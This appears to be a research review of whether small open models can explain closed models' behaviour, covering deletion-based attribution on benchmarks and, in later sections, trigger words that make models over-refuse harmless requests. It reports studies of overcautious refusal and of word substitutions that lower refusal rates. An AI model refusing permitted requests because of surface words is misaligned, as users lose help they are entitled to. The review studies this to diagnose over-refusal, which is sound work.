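In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term Rashomon effect for situations in which several models describe the same data equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for the form relevant here, in which models assign the same class to an input but each links that class to different features of the input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examined 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different importance scores. The disagreement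 arose mainly between models of different types, such as linear formulas and decision trees, while models of the same type agreed strongly. Almost all chat models are of one type, the transformer, so this finding alone gives no reason to expect their importance scores to disagree.

Agreement on answers is also easy to overrate. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. But real models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one dataset, when two models were both wrong, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. More accurate models also had more errors in common. This supports the argument from homogeneity, but it doesn't show which parts of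 the question led to the models' answers.

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, looked at those parts directly by making the same deletions in the prompts of eleven models.

### Splitting the effect of a deletion

Their measure follows from the way a language model turns its internal state into probabilities. After the last layer, this state is a long list of numbers, $z$. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, $u_t$, and the token's raw score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

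$$\text{logit}_t = z \cdot u_t$$

Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the hidden total over the vocabulary. For a true-or-false question, the log-odds are therefore

$$\ell(x) = z \cdot u_{\text{true}} - z \cdot u_{\text{false}} = z \cdot v, \qquad v = u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}$$

The list $v$ is the readout direction. Log-odds measure how far the state lies along it.

Deleting a sentence changes the state from $z$ to $z'$. With $\Delta z = z - z'$, the effect on the answer is

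$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\lVert \Delta z \rVert$ is the size of the change and $\theta$ the angle between the change and the readout direction. The length $\lVert v \rVert$ is the same for every prompt, so a sentence's score depends on how much its removal moves the state and on how well that movement lines up with the readout direction.

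Suppose $\lVert v \rVert$ is 1. Deleting one sentence moves the state by 10 units, almost at right angles to the readout direction, with a cosine of 0.05, so its score is 0.5. Deleting another moves the state by only 2 units but with a cosine of 0.4, so its score is 0.8. The second sentence matters more to the answer, although deleting it changes the model's state far less. In one typical pair of models, most of the cosines were near zero and the largest were about 0.4.

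The equation applies to the state after a final normalisation step, which rescales the whole list. A deletion can also affect the answer by changing this rescaling, and this effect accounts for roughly 15 to 23% of each score.

Anyone with access to a model's log-probabilities can compute $\Delta\ell$, even if the model is closed. Computing the size and the alignment requires the model's internal numbers. Outsiders can therefore tell that a closed model responds differently from an open one to the same deletion, but not which of the two factors is responsible.

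The algebra also explains why $r^2$ is used to measure agreement. If one model's state were a linear transformation of another's, and the same transformation matched up their readout directions, the two models' scores would be proportional and $r^2$ would be 1. A low $r^2$ rules out this relation, though the models could still be similar in looser ways.

### Comparing eleven models

The five open models were Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters. The other six, which ran on remote servers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Those three Llama models count as closed here although their weights are public. The eleven models make 55 pairs, and the figures below are medians over pairs unless otherwise stated.

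Most of the evidence comes from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage from Wikipedia. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, including the instructions and the question, and recorded the change in log-odds between True and False. In a second experiment, they deleted single words, using 10,000 deletions drawn at random from a pool of 476,154.

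The models' log-odds on the full prompts agreed with an $r^2$ of 0.718 (a correlation of about 0.85). The $r^2$ was 0.451 for sentence deletions (about 0.67) and 0.168 for single words (about 0.41), so one model's word scores account for only about a sixth of the variation in another's. In AttriBoT's tests, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had an $r^2$ of about 0.88 on HotpotQA, but on BoolQ the median $r^2$ between the 8B model and three larger models in its family was only 0.450.

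Choosing a surrogate from the target's own family helped a little. For sentence deletions, $r^2$ was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them. For single words the gap was wider (0.258 within, 0.161 across), but most of the variation was unexplained even within a family. Pairs of an open and a closed model, the case that matters in practice, were below the overall medians, at 0.404 for sentences and 0.130 for words.

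The other benchmarks show the same order. In WinoGrande, the model must decide what a missing word in a sentence refers to. In ANLI, it must decide whether one statement follows from another, in three rounds of increasing difficulty, and in RACE it answers multiple-choice questions about a text. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so the table gives their RV coefficient, which generalises $r^2$ and tends to be higher.

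| Benchmark | Agreement on answers | Agreement on sentence deletions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

The figures for ANLI and RACE are less certain. The hosted models returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, so on ANLI between 13.5% and 51% of the answer labels were missing, depending on the model. Chlenski and colleagues filled these gaps with a value slightly below the lowest observed. On BoolQ they instead left out the affected cases, which were those where a hosted model was most certain of its answer.

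A value of 0.451 is hard to interpret without knowing what models with nothing in common would score and how high the measure can go. To estimate the lower limit, the researchers shuffled one model's scores among sentences that matched in role (instruction, passage or question), position, correct answer and both models' answers. This removes any agreement about what a particular sentence means. The remaining $r^2$ was 0.175, almost entirely because of the question, since deleting it moves any model away from whatever answer it gave. When they used only sentences from the passage, the shuffled value fell to 0.017, but the unshuffled value fell only to 0.404. The agreement about the passage is therefore real, though moderate. The 0.175 limit applies to sentence deletions, so it doesn't show that the 0.168 for single words is no better than chance.

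For the upper limit, they ran every model five more times. The open models gave identical results, but hosted models can give slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt. If $\rho_M$ is the correlation between two runs of model $M$, then

$$F_{\text{attr}}(S, T) \le \rho_S \, \rho_T$$

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the lowest limit of any pair, 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Noise therefore explains almost none of the gap between 0.451 and 1. It doesn't explain the drop for single words either, since the correlation between open models, which have no such noise, fell from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. The repeat runs also showed that hosted models change over time. Gemini gave the same output in all five runs, but its scores correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier.

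In another experiment, on 400 ANLI prompts, Chlenski and colleagues changed the instructions instead of deleting text. They used GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, to write ten alternatives to the original instructions, and gave all ten to every model. The models' answers became more alike, with the average $r^2$ rising from 0.385 to 0.480, but the shifts caused by the new instructions had an average $r^2$ of only 0.092. The shifts in GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers were nearly unrelated (0.095), even though the two models agreed closely on the answers themselves (0.840). When models were given instructions tuned for another model, their accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average.

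### The effect of the correct answer

In a 2026 conference abstract, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that agreement on answers "substantially overstates" agreement on what led to them. Their later analysis qualifies that comparison, because BoolQ mixes questions whose correct answers are True and False, and this alone can produce a high $r^2$ for the answers.

Suppose, for example, that two models' log-odds average +8 on the True questions and −8 on the False ones, and that each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the other's. With equal numbers of True and False questions, the correlation is 64 / (64 + 9) = 0.88 and $r^2$ is 0.77. Among the True questions alone, $r^2$ is zero. The high overall figure shows only that both models usually find the right answer. Deletion scores are less affected because each is the difference between two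 log-odds from the same question.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for each correct answer separately, and again for the questions that both models of a pair got right.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on sentence deletions | Pairs (of 55) with more agreement on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer True | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
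| Correct answer False | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 |
| Both right, correct answer True | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Both right, correct answer False | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons mostly disappears among questions with the same correct answer. Among those that both models also get right, the gap reverses, and the models agree much more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. Part of this reversal is a statistical effect, because selecting questions this way narrows the range of log-odds, which usually lowers a correlation. Still, the claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons is too strong for these data. The data support the more modest claim that models respond to sentence deletions in moderately similar ways. The high agreement on answers is little evidence of how similar those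 responses are, because it mostly reflects both models being right.

Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing among surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, those that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on deletions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Ten of those pairs include the smallest Qwen model, which matched poorly on both and may have raised the correlation. A user could compare several small models with the target on full prompts, which takes one run per prompt, and then make deletions only with the best candidate.

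### Similar attention, different effects

For the five open models, the researchers could also compare the size and the alignment of each change in the internal state. Across all sentences, the $r^2$ between models was 0.843 for size but only 0.201 for alignment. At first sight, a deletion seems to change different models' internal states by about the same amount but in different directions.

Much of the agreement on size, however, arises because deleting part of the instructions changes every model's state a great deal, whatever the passage is about. Shuffling scores among sentences with the same role and position still gave 0.681. On passage sentences alone, the sizes agreed with an $r^2$ of 0.599 and the alignments with 0.137. The deletion scores of the same pairs agreed with 0.394, so the poor match in alignment does not limit the match in scores, as Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge.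 This is probably because the comparison of alignments counts every deletion equally, including those that change the state so little that their direction hardly matters.

They also measured where in the models the agreement arises by reading the log-odds after every layer instead of only the last. Through the first half of the layers, the models' deletion scores barely agreed, with an $r^2$ of at most about 0.08. Agreement rose sharply soon after the halfway point and reached about 0.40 at the last layer. A randomly chosen direction gave 0.11 there, so about a quarter of the final agreement is unrelated to the choice between True and False.

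The models' attention patterns were far more alike than their deletion scores, which measure how removing text changes a model's answer. With attention averaged over all heads and layers, the open models agreed with an $r^2$ of 0.904, and even the smallest Qwen attended to the same text as the larger Qwen models. But a surrogate's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's deletion scores.

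The value of 0.002 understates how well attention predicts deletion scores, because deletion scores have a sign and attention weights do not. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of the effect, average attention accounted for 0.20 of the variation. Part of that came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. For passage sentences, average and maximum attention accounted for 0.12 to 0.14 of the variation, or 0.09 to 0.11 after a correction for sentence length.

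The size of the change in the surrogate's state, another internal signal, did much better. On the same passage sentences, it accounted for 0.425 of the variation in the size of another model's effects, or 0.398 after the correction for length. The surrogate's internal signals can therefore give some indication of how much a sentence matters to a closed model, but much less of the direction in which it pushes the model. The researchers call this pattern an access-validity inversion. Signals that require access to a model's internals are stable across models but give little information about causes, while deletions, which need only log-probabilities, measure causes by design.

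*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models agree more on attention than on influence, based on 16 models from six families and 100 documents. The rank correlation between two models was 0.77 for attention per token and 0.48 to 0.63 for three gradient-based estimates of a token's influence. Scores from different documents had a correlation of about 0.03, so the agreement on influence was well above chance here too.

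Doubts about attention as an explanation go back to at least 2019. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two early experiments. Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and got identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed the output little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes changed it drastically.

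Attention does contain information about causes, but simple averages lose much of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method that learns a coefficient for each attention head. Training it on 2,000 examples, with 32 random sets of deletions each, required about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then took less than half as long as one more run. On question answering and summaries, the scores were about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every new example. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which average attention worked poorly.

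Chlenski and colleagues tested averaging attention, taking its maximum and tracing it through the layers, but they did not test learned coefficients. Coefficients fitted to one model do not apply directly to another, whose heads differ in number and function. One could instead fit coefficients for a small model's heads to the effects of deleting tokens from a closed model's prompts. This would take many queries to the closed model at first and few later.

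These results also help explain why speculative prefill works. A small model can pick out the text that a large one needs because both attend to similar passages.

### When a small model identified the right sentence

A median over thousands of prompts conceals large differences between them. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for the prompts on which Qwen 2.5 14B gives a good explanation of GPT-4o. Their criterion uses only the small model's own deletion scores. For each passage sentence $i$, they computed how strongly it supports the answer that the model gave:

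$$s_i = \Delta\ell_i \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\ell)$$

Suppose Qwen has log-odds of −4, so its answer is False, and deleting a sentence raises them to +1. The deletion score is −5, and multiplying it by the sign of $\ell$, which is −1, gives a support of 5. The model's support on that prompt is the highest value among the passage sentences, and it is large when the answer depends heavily on one sentence.

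On the third of prompts where Qwen's support was highest, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most content words with the question, which requires no model, matched it 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success on these prompts thus comes from finding the sentence that repeats the question's words, although Qwen did better than word matching and its scores also tracked the size of GPT-4o's effects more closely.

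The pattern held for all six hosted models. With Qwen as the surrogate, the match ranged from 76% to 86% on the high-support prompts and from 43% to 53% on the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 70% to 84% and from 42% to 48%. The hosted models matched each other no better than they matched the surrogates. A typical pair had the same top sentence 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support prompts and 49% of the time on the rest. Qwen's small size alone therefore can't explain the mismatch on the remaining prompts, since replacing Qwen with a larger model would not have helped.

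Confidence would be an easier criterion because it takes only one run of the model. The next table shows the results of ranking the prompts by confidence instead and again separating the top third. The figures are medians over the six hosted models, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the surrogate.

| Ranking of the prompts | Same top sentence, highest third | Same top sentence, rest |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's support | 82% | 49% |
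| Surrogate's confidence | 57% | 61% |
| Target's confidence | 66% | 58% |

Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B both matched the hosted models slightly less often where they were most confident, so a surrogate's confidence does not identify the cases where it will match them. A model can be very confident in an answer that does not depend on any one sentence, for example because the passage makes the same point several times.

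The case study has two limits that matter for refusals. First, the surrogate answered True on 82% to 86% of the high-support prompts. A true statement usually has a sentence in the passage that confirms it, but a false one may be false because of something the passage leaves out, and deletion cannot attribute an omission to any sentence. Second, when Qwen answered False, the match was only 53% to 68% on high-support prompts, compared with 44% to 52% on the others.

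Agreement on the top sentence also depended on whether the models made the same mistake. On high-support prompts that a hosted model answered wrongly, it had the same top sentence as Qwen 66% to 80% of the time when Qwen made the same mistake. When Qwen was right, this fell to between 40% and 49%, about the same as on low-support prompts.

### What might carry over to refusals

Chlenski and colleagues did not measure refusals. Models agree on BoolQ answers mostly because they answer correctly, but refusals depend on each model's safety training and have no correct answer that all models share, so it is uncertain whether models would even agree on what to refuse.

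*RefusalBench* (2026) compares how often different models refused each of 141 prompts about biological research. DeepSeek R1's refusal rates had a negative rank correlation with those of all four Anthropic models, between −0.23 and −0.33. Nearly all the harmless prompts that DeepSeek R1 refused were requests for bioinformatics scripts. A surrogate with that pattern would be worse than random guessing at predicting which prompts the Anthropic models refuse, even without having to identify the words that caused the refusals.

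A small model is a safer proxy for a large model from the same family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more stable within families than across them, even over several generations and sizes. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, the over-refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B and 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, while the Qwen models kept low rates. However, two models with similar rates may refuse different prompts, or refuse the same prompts because of different words.

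The lesson about correct answers does apply to refusal. Many refusal tests, such as XSTest, mix harmful and harmless prompts. Two models that refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones will have similar log-odds overall, even if they disagree completely about which harmless prompts come close to a refusal. Over-refusal happens among the harmless prompts, so anyone testing a surrogate for it should compute agreement on those prompts separately.

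It is less clear which of the two main figures for deletions is more relevant. Studies of refusal usually score words, which suggests the 0.168 is more relevant, but word scores for refusal may agree better than word scores on BoolQ. Most words in a Wikipedia passage have almost no effect on a true-or-false question, and small effects are the hardest to match. Requests that a model might refuse are often only a sentence long, and Zhang and colleagues found that inserting or replacing a single word can change whether a model refuses.

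The case study suggests that a surrogate's support could be a useful sign when a refusal depends on one alarming word, much as a True answer can depend on one confirming sentence. Compliance is more like a False answer. A model may comply because nothing in the prompt is alarming, and deleting parts of the prompt cannot identify the absence of a dangerous word as the reason. This is only an analogy and needs testing on refusals.

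Over-refusals are the hardest case for a surrogate because they are mistakes. If a large model wrongly refuses a question about killing a Python process and the small model would answer it, the BoolQ results give little reason to trust the small model's importance scores to show which word caused the refusal. Those scores would be more credible if the small model wrongly refused the same question. A researcher could therefore start with the over-refusals that both models make, and compute token importance for the others on the large model.

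Such tests have become harder to run on closed models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

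Without log-probabilities, researchers have to count refusals in sampled answers, which is noisy for a single prompt. So it is easier to test whether two models respond to the same trigger words in general than whether the same word caused a particular refusal in both.

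## The case for a shared core of refusal triggers

The third view holds that models share a core of trigger words and differ on the rest. If so, a small model's scores will correctly identify only some of a large model's triggers, and their usefulness will depend on how many triggers the models share. The studies behind this view measured refusals directly, unlike most of the evidence on question answering.

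### How safety training creates trigger words

In safety training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Many of these requests contain words like "kill" and "steal", so the model may learn to associate refusal with those words as well as with harmful intent. Models from different developers would then share triggers if their training data contained the same words.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) created such triggers on purpose. They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training, and trained it on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. The responses to the harmful requests explained what was wrong with them but contained no stock refusal. For each of five further versions, they chose one word and added a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", only where the harmful request contained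 that word. This changed about 51 of the 256 responses. They then asked each version harmless questions, 50 for each word. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the models answered.

| Word in the question | No refusal statements | Statements tied to another word | Statements tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 80 to 86 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 80 to 86 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
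| steal | 64 | 64 to 70 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88 to 90 | 72 |

For every word, the model answered least often when the refusal statements were paired with that word. Some effects are small. The drop for "kill" from 82% to 76% is three questions out of 50, and most of the drop for "money" occurred no matter which word was paired with the refusal statements.

Kim and Kim also compared two versions of the model, one trained on explanations alone and the other on explanations that always began with a refusal statement. Both complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. On the safe XSTest prompts, the version trained on explanations alone complied 71% of the time, while the other complied only 39% of the time.

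The two versions also responded to different words. The researchers blanked out one token at a time, measured how the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer changed, and inspected the results by hand for 79 safe XSTest prompts. In the version trained with refusal statements, the most influential tokens were risky-looking words in 61% of the prompts and meaningless ones in another 30%. In the version trained only on explanations, the most influential tokens carried the meaning of the request in 99% of the prompts. These are not strictly refusal scores, because a change in uncertainty can come from a push towards either refusal or compliance. But the two versions have the same size, architecture and original training, and differ only in the form of 256 training responses. Models from one family may therefore have different triggers if their safety training differs.

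Harmless parts of a harmful request can become triggers too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The request contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse other requests with these phrases. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from the training requests. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers, it refused 71.4%. The trained model refused 45.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the harmless requests to resemble the training data less.

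This suggests that a model's triggers depend on the particular requests in its safety training. Xue and colleagues found more evidence for this by changing the ordinary requests in the training mixture. The model refused 57% of the harmless prompts in a set of everyday conversations when the mixture included about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but only 21% when it instead included 248 examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful requests. With the smaller set, the model also complied slightly more often with harmful requests. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) likewise reports that refusals depended less on sensitive words after a model learned to reflect on a request's safety before answering, but this analysis covered only five prompts.

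Models trained on similar harmful requests should therefore share some triggers. Differences in their training data and in the form of the refusals should also give each model some triggers of its own. These experiments don't show how much the triggers of existing models overlap.

### Measuring one word's push towards refusal

Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap in eight chat models. Five were Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the others were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Phi-4-mini. The researchers developed their methods on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (the 4B model below) and then applied them to the other seven.

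They first established that a single word can affect refusal in all eight models. They took 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time and added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

Sampling ten answers for every word in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the researchers looked for a cheaper measure in the models' internal states. They appended 24 harm-related words to each of 96 prompts, and made a second version of every prompt with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden" in place of "bomb". They then compared the model's state just before it began to answer:

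$$D_{pw} = h^{\text{harm}}_{pw} - h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $h_{pw}$ is the state for prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, and $\mu$ is the average difference over all 2,304 combinations. $A_p$ is the average for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, $B_w$ is the average for word pair $w$ minus $\mu$, and $I_{pw}$ is the remainder. For example, suppose the state were a single number, and two words shifted it by 5 and 3 on one prompt and by 3 and 1 on another. The overall average would be 3, the prompt effects and word effects would both be +1 and −1, and the remainder would be zero.

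In the 4B model, the common part $\mu$ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the differences, the prompt for 32%, the word for 15% and the remainder for 23%. Harm words therefore moved the state in broadly the same direction, and the shift depended more on the prompt than on the word.

The common part $\mu$ defines a direction along which one can score any word. The researchers tested this direction on prompt-word combinations they had left out when calculating it. The harm word moved the state along the direction in 95% of cases. Larger movements also tended to accompany larger rises in refusal (rank correlation 0.65, after removing the average effect of each prompt and each word).

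A word's score is then the average movement that it causes when one appends it to a set of prompts:

$$t_w = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \frac{(h_{p+w} - h_p) \cdot \hat\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $h_{p+w}$ is the state with the word appended, $\hat\mu$ is the common direction scaled to length 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's position along that direction over a fixed set of prompts. Unlike leave-one-out ablation, this method adds a word instead of removing one, and it gives each word a single score for many prompts. It requires the model's weights, so it works on an open surrogate but not on a closed target.

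For the 4B model, the researchers scored 71,583 words on 48 harmless prompts that the model refuses, about 3.4 million combinations. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime scored highest. The researchers had also compiled 99 harm-related words from published classifications of harm. All of them scored above the 84th percentile and 52 were in the top 1%, so people can evidently guess many of the triggers without running a model.

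### How far the word tables agree

Zhang and colleagues made a table of word scores for each of the other seven models, using that model's own direction. The rank correlation with the 4B model's table ranged from 0.36 for Phi-4-mini to 0.76 for the 9B Qwen model. Between pairs of the seven tables, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 and was highest among the Qwen models.

Sixty words were in the top 1% of all eight tables. The top 1% of each table contains about 716 words, so this shared core makes up about 8% of each model's strongest triggers. That share is small, but it is far more than chance would produce, since the top 1% of eight unrelated tables would almost certainly have no words in common.

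Requiring a word to be in all eight lists is also strict. When the researchers split the 4B model's prompts into two halves and made a table from each, the two tables shared only 81 of their top 100 words on average. If eight models had exactly the same triggers and each noisy table independently included 80% of them, only $0.8^8$, or 17%, would be in every table, which is about 120 words out of 716. This rough calculation suggests that the count of 60 understates the real overlap.

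The correlations over the whole vocabulary have a different weakness. Most words have little effect on refusal, and in the 4B model's table 80% of words score between −0.43 and +0.15 standard deviations. Spearman's correlation gives the order of these words as much weight as the order of the strong triggers. Part of the agreement may also have nothing to do with meaning. In another table for the 4B model, a word's length, frequency and number of tokens predicted its score with a rank correlation of 0.46. Models could agree partly because they all react differently to rare or long words than to common or short ones.

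The other seven tables rest on only eight prompts each, which makes them noisier. The 4B model's data give an idea of how much this matters. Its two half-tables, from 24 prompts each, had a rank correlation of 0.95. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, relates the reliability $r_k$ of an average over $k$ prompts to the reliability $r_1$ of a single prompt:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k - 1)\,r_1}$$

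With $r_{24} = 0.95$, this gives $r_1 \approx 0.44$, $r_8 \approx 0.86$ and $r_{48} \approx 0.97$. If the other models' scores vary between prompts as much as the 4B model's do, the highest correlation to expect between a table from eight prompts and one from 48 is about $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.97} \approx 0.92$. The small number of prompts would then explain little of the gap between the observed correlations and 1.

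The kind of prompt matters much more. Zhang and colleagues made a second table for the 4B model from 40 ordinary prompts that it almost never refuses. The rank correlation between this table and the first was only 0.32. Common trigger words had very different percentiles in the two tables.

| Word | Prompts that the model refuses | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
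| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

Changing the prompts therefore altered the 4B model's ranking at least as much as switching to any of the other seven models. The ordinary prompts were also much longer (90 to 170 words, compared with an average of 19), so length may be part of the reason. But the result fits what the crossed design found, which is that a word's effect depended heavily on the prompt. A word like "gun" may matter much more in a request that already looks suspicious than in an ordinary one.

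This complicates the comparison between models. The seven other tables all used eight prompts that the 4B model refuses, which the researchers picked because their individual rankings came closest to the 4B model's overall table. Other models may not refuse these prompts. On a larger set of harmless prompts that most of the eight models refuse, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen refused 90% of the time but Llama only 13%. For Llama, the eight prompts may have been more like ordinary prompts, and its table could differ from the 4B model's for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would score each model on prompts that it is about equally likely to refuse.

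The words at the top of the tables may also not be triggers in the sense used here, meaning words that raise the chance of refusal whatever the request means. The researchers appended ten of the highest-scoring words from the second table to 20 harmless prompts that the 4B model almost never refuses. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. Adding a sexual term to a request for a story can change what the user seems to be asking for. Some of the shared core may therefore exist because the models refuse the same topics, not because they are oversensitive to the same words.

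### Using a small model's table to predict a larger model's refusals

An experiment on new words and prompts comes closest to testing a surrogate directly. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 words and appended each to prompts that the model refuses about half the time. They used 64 such prompts for the 4B model and 32 for each of the others, half harmless and half harmful. They sampled 20 answers to every prompt and compared the change in the refusal rate with the word's score.

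The word ranking from the 4B model's own table had a correlation of 0.92 with the words' effect on that model's refusals. For each of the other models, the researchers tried both that model's own table and the 4B model's.

| Model that answered | Its own table | The 4B model's table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
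| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The row for the 27-billion-parameter model is the most relevant to the use of small surrogates. Word rankings from the table of a model about one seventh its size had a correlation of 0.70 with the words' effects on the larger model's refusals, compared with 0.78 for the larger model's own table. With only 40 words, this difference could easily be due to chance. A conventional 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.50 to 0.83.

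For five of the seven models, the model's own table was more accurate than the 4B model's table. This comparison slightly favours the 4B model's table, which used 48 prompts while the others used eight. The 4B model's table was a little more accurate within its own family, with an average correlation of 0.76 for the four other Qwen models and 0.67 for the three models from other developers. But for the smallest Qwen, its correlation was only 0.74, compared with 0.96 for that model's own table, so the two tables were not interchangeable even though the models belong to the same family.

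The researchers selected the 40 words deliberately rather than at random. They took 24 from eight bands, ranging from the bottom 1% to the top 1%, and chose words that two tables placed in the same band. For the seven other models, the two tables were the model's own and the 4B model's. The tables disagreed on the remaining 16 words. The first group favors both tables because it includes words from the extreme bands and only words on which the tables agree. The second group makes differences between the tables easier to detect. Both correlations would probably be lower with randomly drawn words, most of which hardly affect refusal.

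The extreme words are the most relevant to someone looking for strong triggers, and the result for those words is encouraging. In the 27-billion-parameter model, words from the top 1% of both tables raised the refusal rate by 32 percentage points more than words from the bottom 1%. A shortlist from a small model would have included some words that affect refusal in the larger one. The experiment does not show how many important words the shortlist would have missed.

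### From a word's average effect to its effect in one prompt

Average scores alone can't explain a particular refusal, so Zhang and colleagues also changed words already in a harmless request.

One experiment replaced one word in each of a set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a large test of over-refusal, with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The word was chosen by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much a model's internal state changed. All eight models then received the same rewritten prompts. Among the prompts that a model had originally refused, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 points (Llama) to 28 points (the 4B model), with a drop of about 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points in any model. This is good evidence that the models share some sensitivity to the same words.

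Some of these synonyms changed the request, however. The researchers had another language model, GPT-6 Luna, compare each rewritten prompt with the original, and it classified 61% of the pairs as equivalent requests. On those prompts, the drops were smaller, between 2 and 16 points.

In another experiment, the researchers used each model's own table to replace a word in each of a set of harmless prompts. They swapped the highest-scoring word for the lowest-scoring option in a list of synonyms. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, about as much as when they searched each prompt for the word by deletion. A table can therefore help find the word responsible for an over-refusal without a new search for every prompt.

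The table was much less useful for predicting how much a replacement would reduce refusals. Across prompts, the difference in table score between the old word and the new one had almost no relation to the drop in refusals, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.16. The shift in the model's internal state on the actual prompt predicted the drop much better, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.80. Average scores were not closely linked to individual effects even when the table came from the same model, so a table from another model is unlikely to do better.

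In XSTest, "kill" is often the most influential word in both the safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, yet the models' internal states separated the two groups almost perfectly. A word list misses this difference because it gives "kill" the same score in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Explaining why a model refused one of these prompts therefore requires scores computed on that prompt, and those scores may differ between models even if the models share a core of trigger words.

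### Common triggers in 25 models

Pu and colleagues looked for triggers in more models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are not public. They compared the 20 most frequent triggers across all 25 models. Models from the same family often had similar triggers. Qwen and Gemma models, for instance, frequently reacted to "sneak" and to the fragment "ians", which ends the names of many nationalities and religious groups. The Llama models' triggers were more varied. Words related to theft or insults ranked highly in several families, and the researchers interpret these words as broadly shared triggers.

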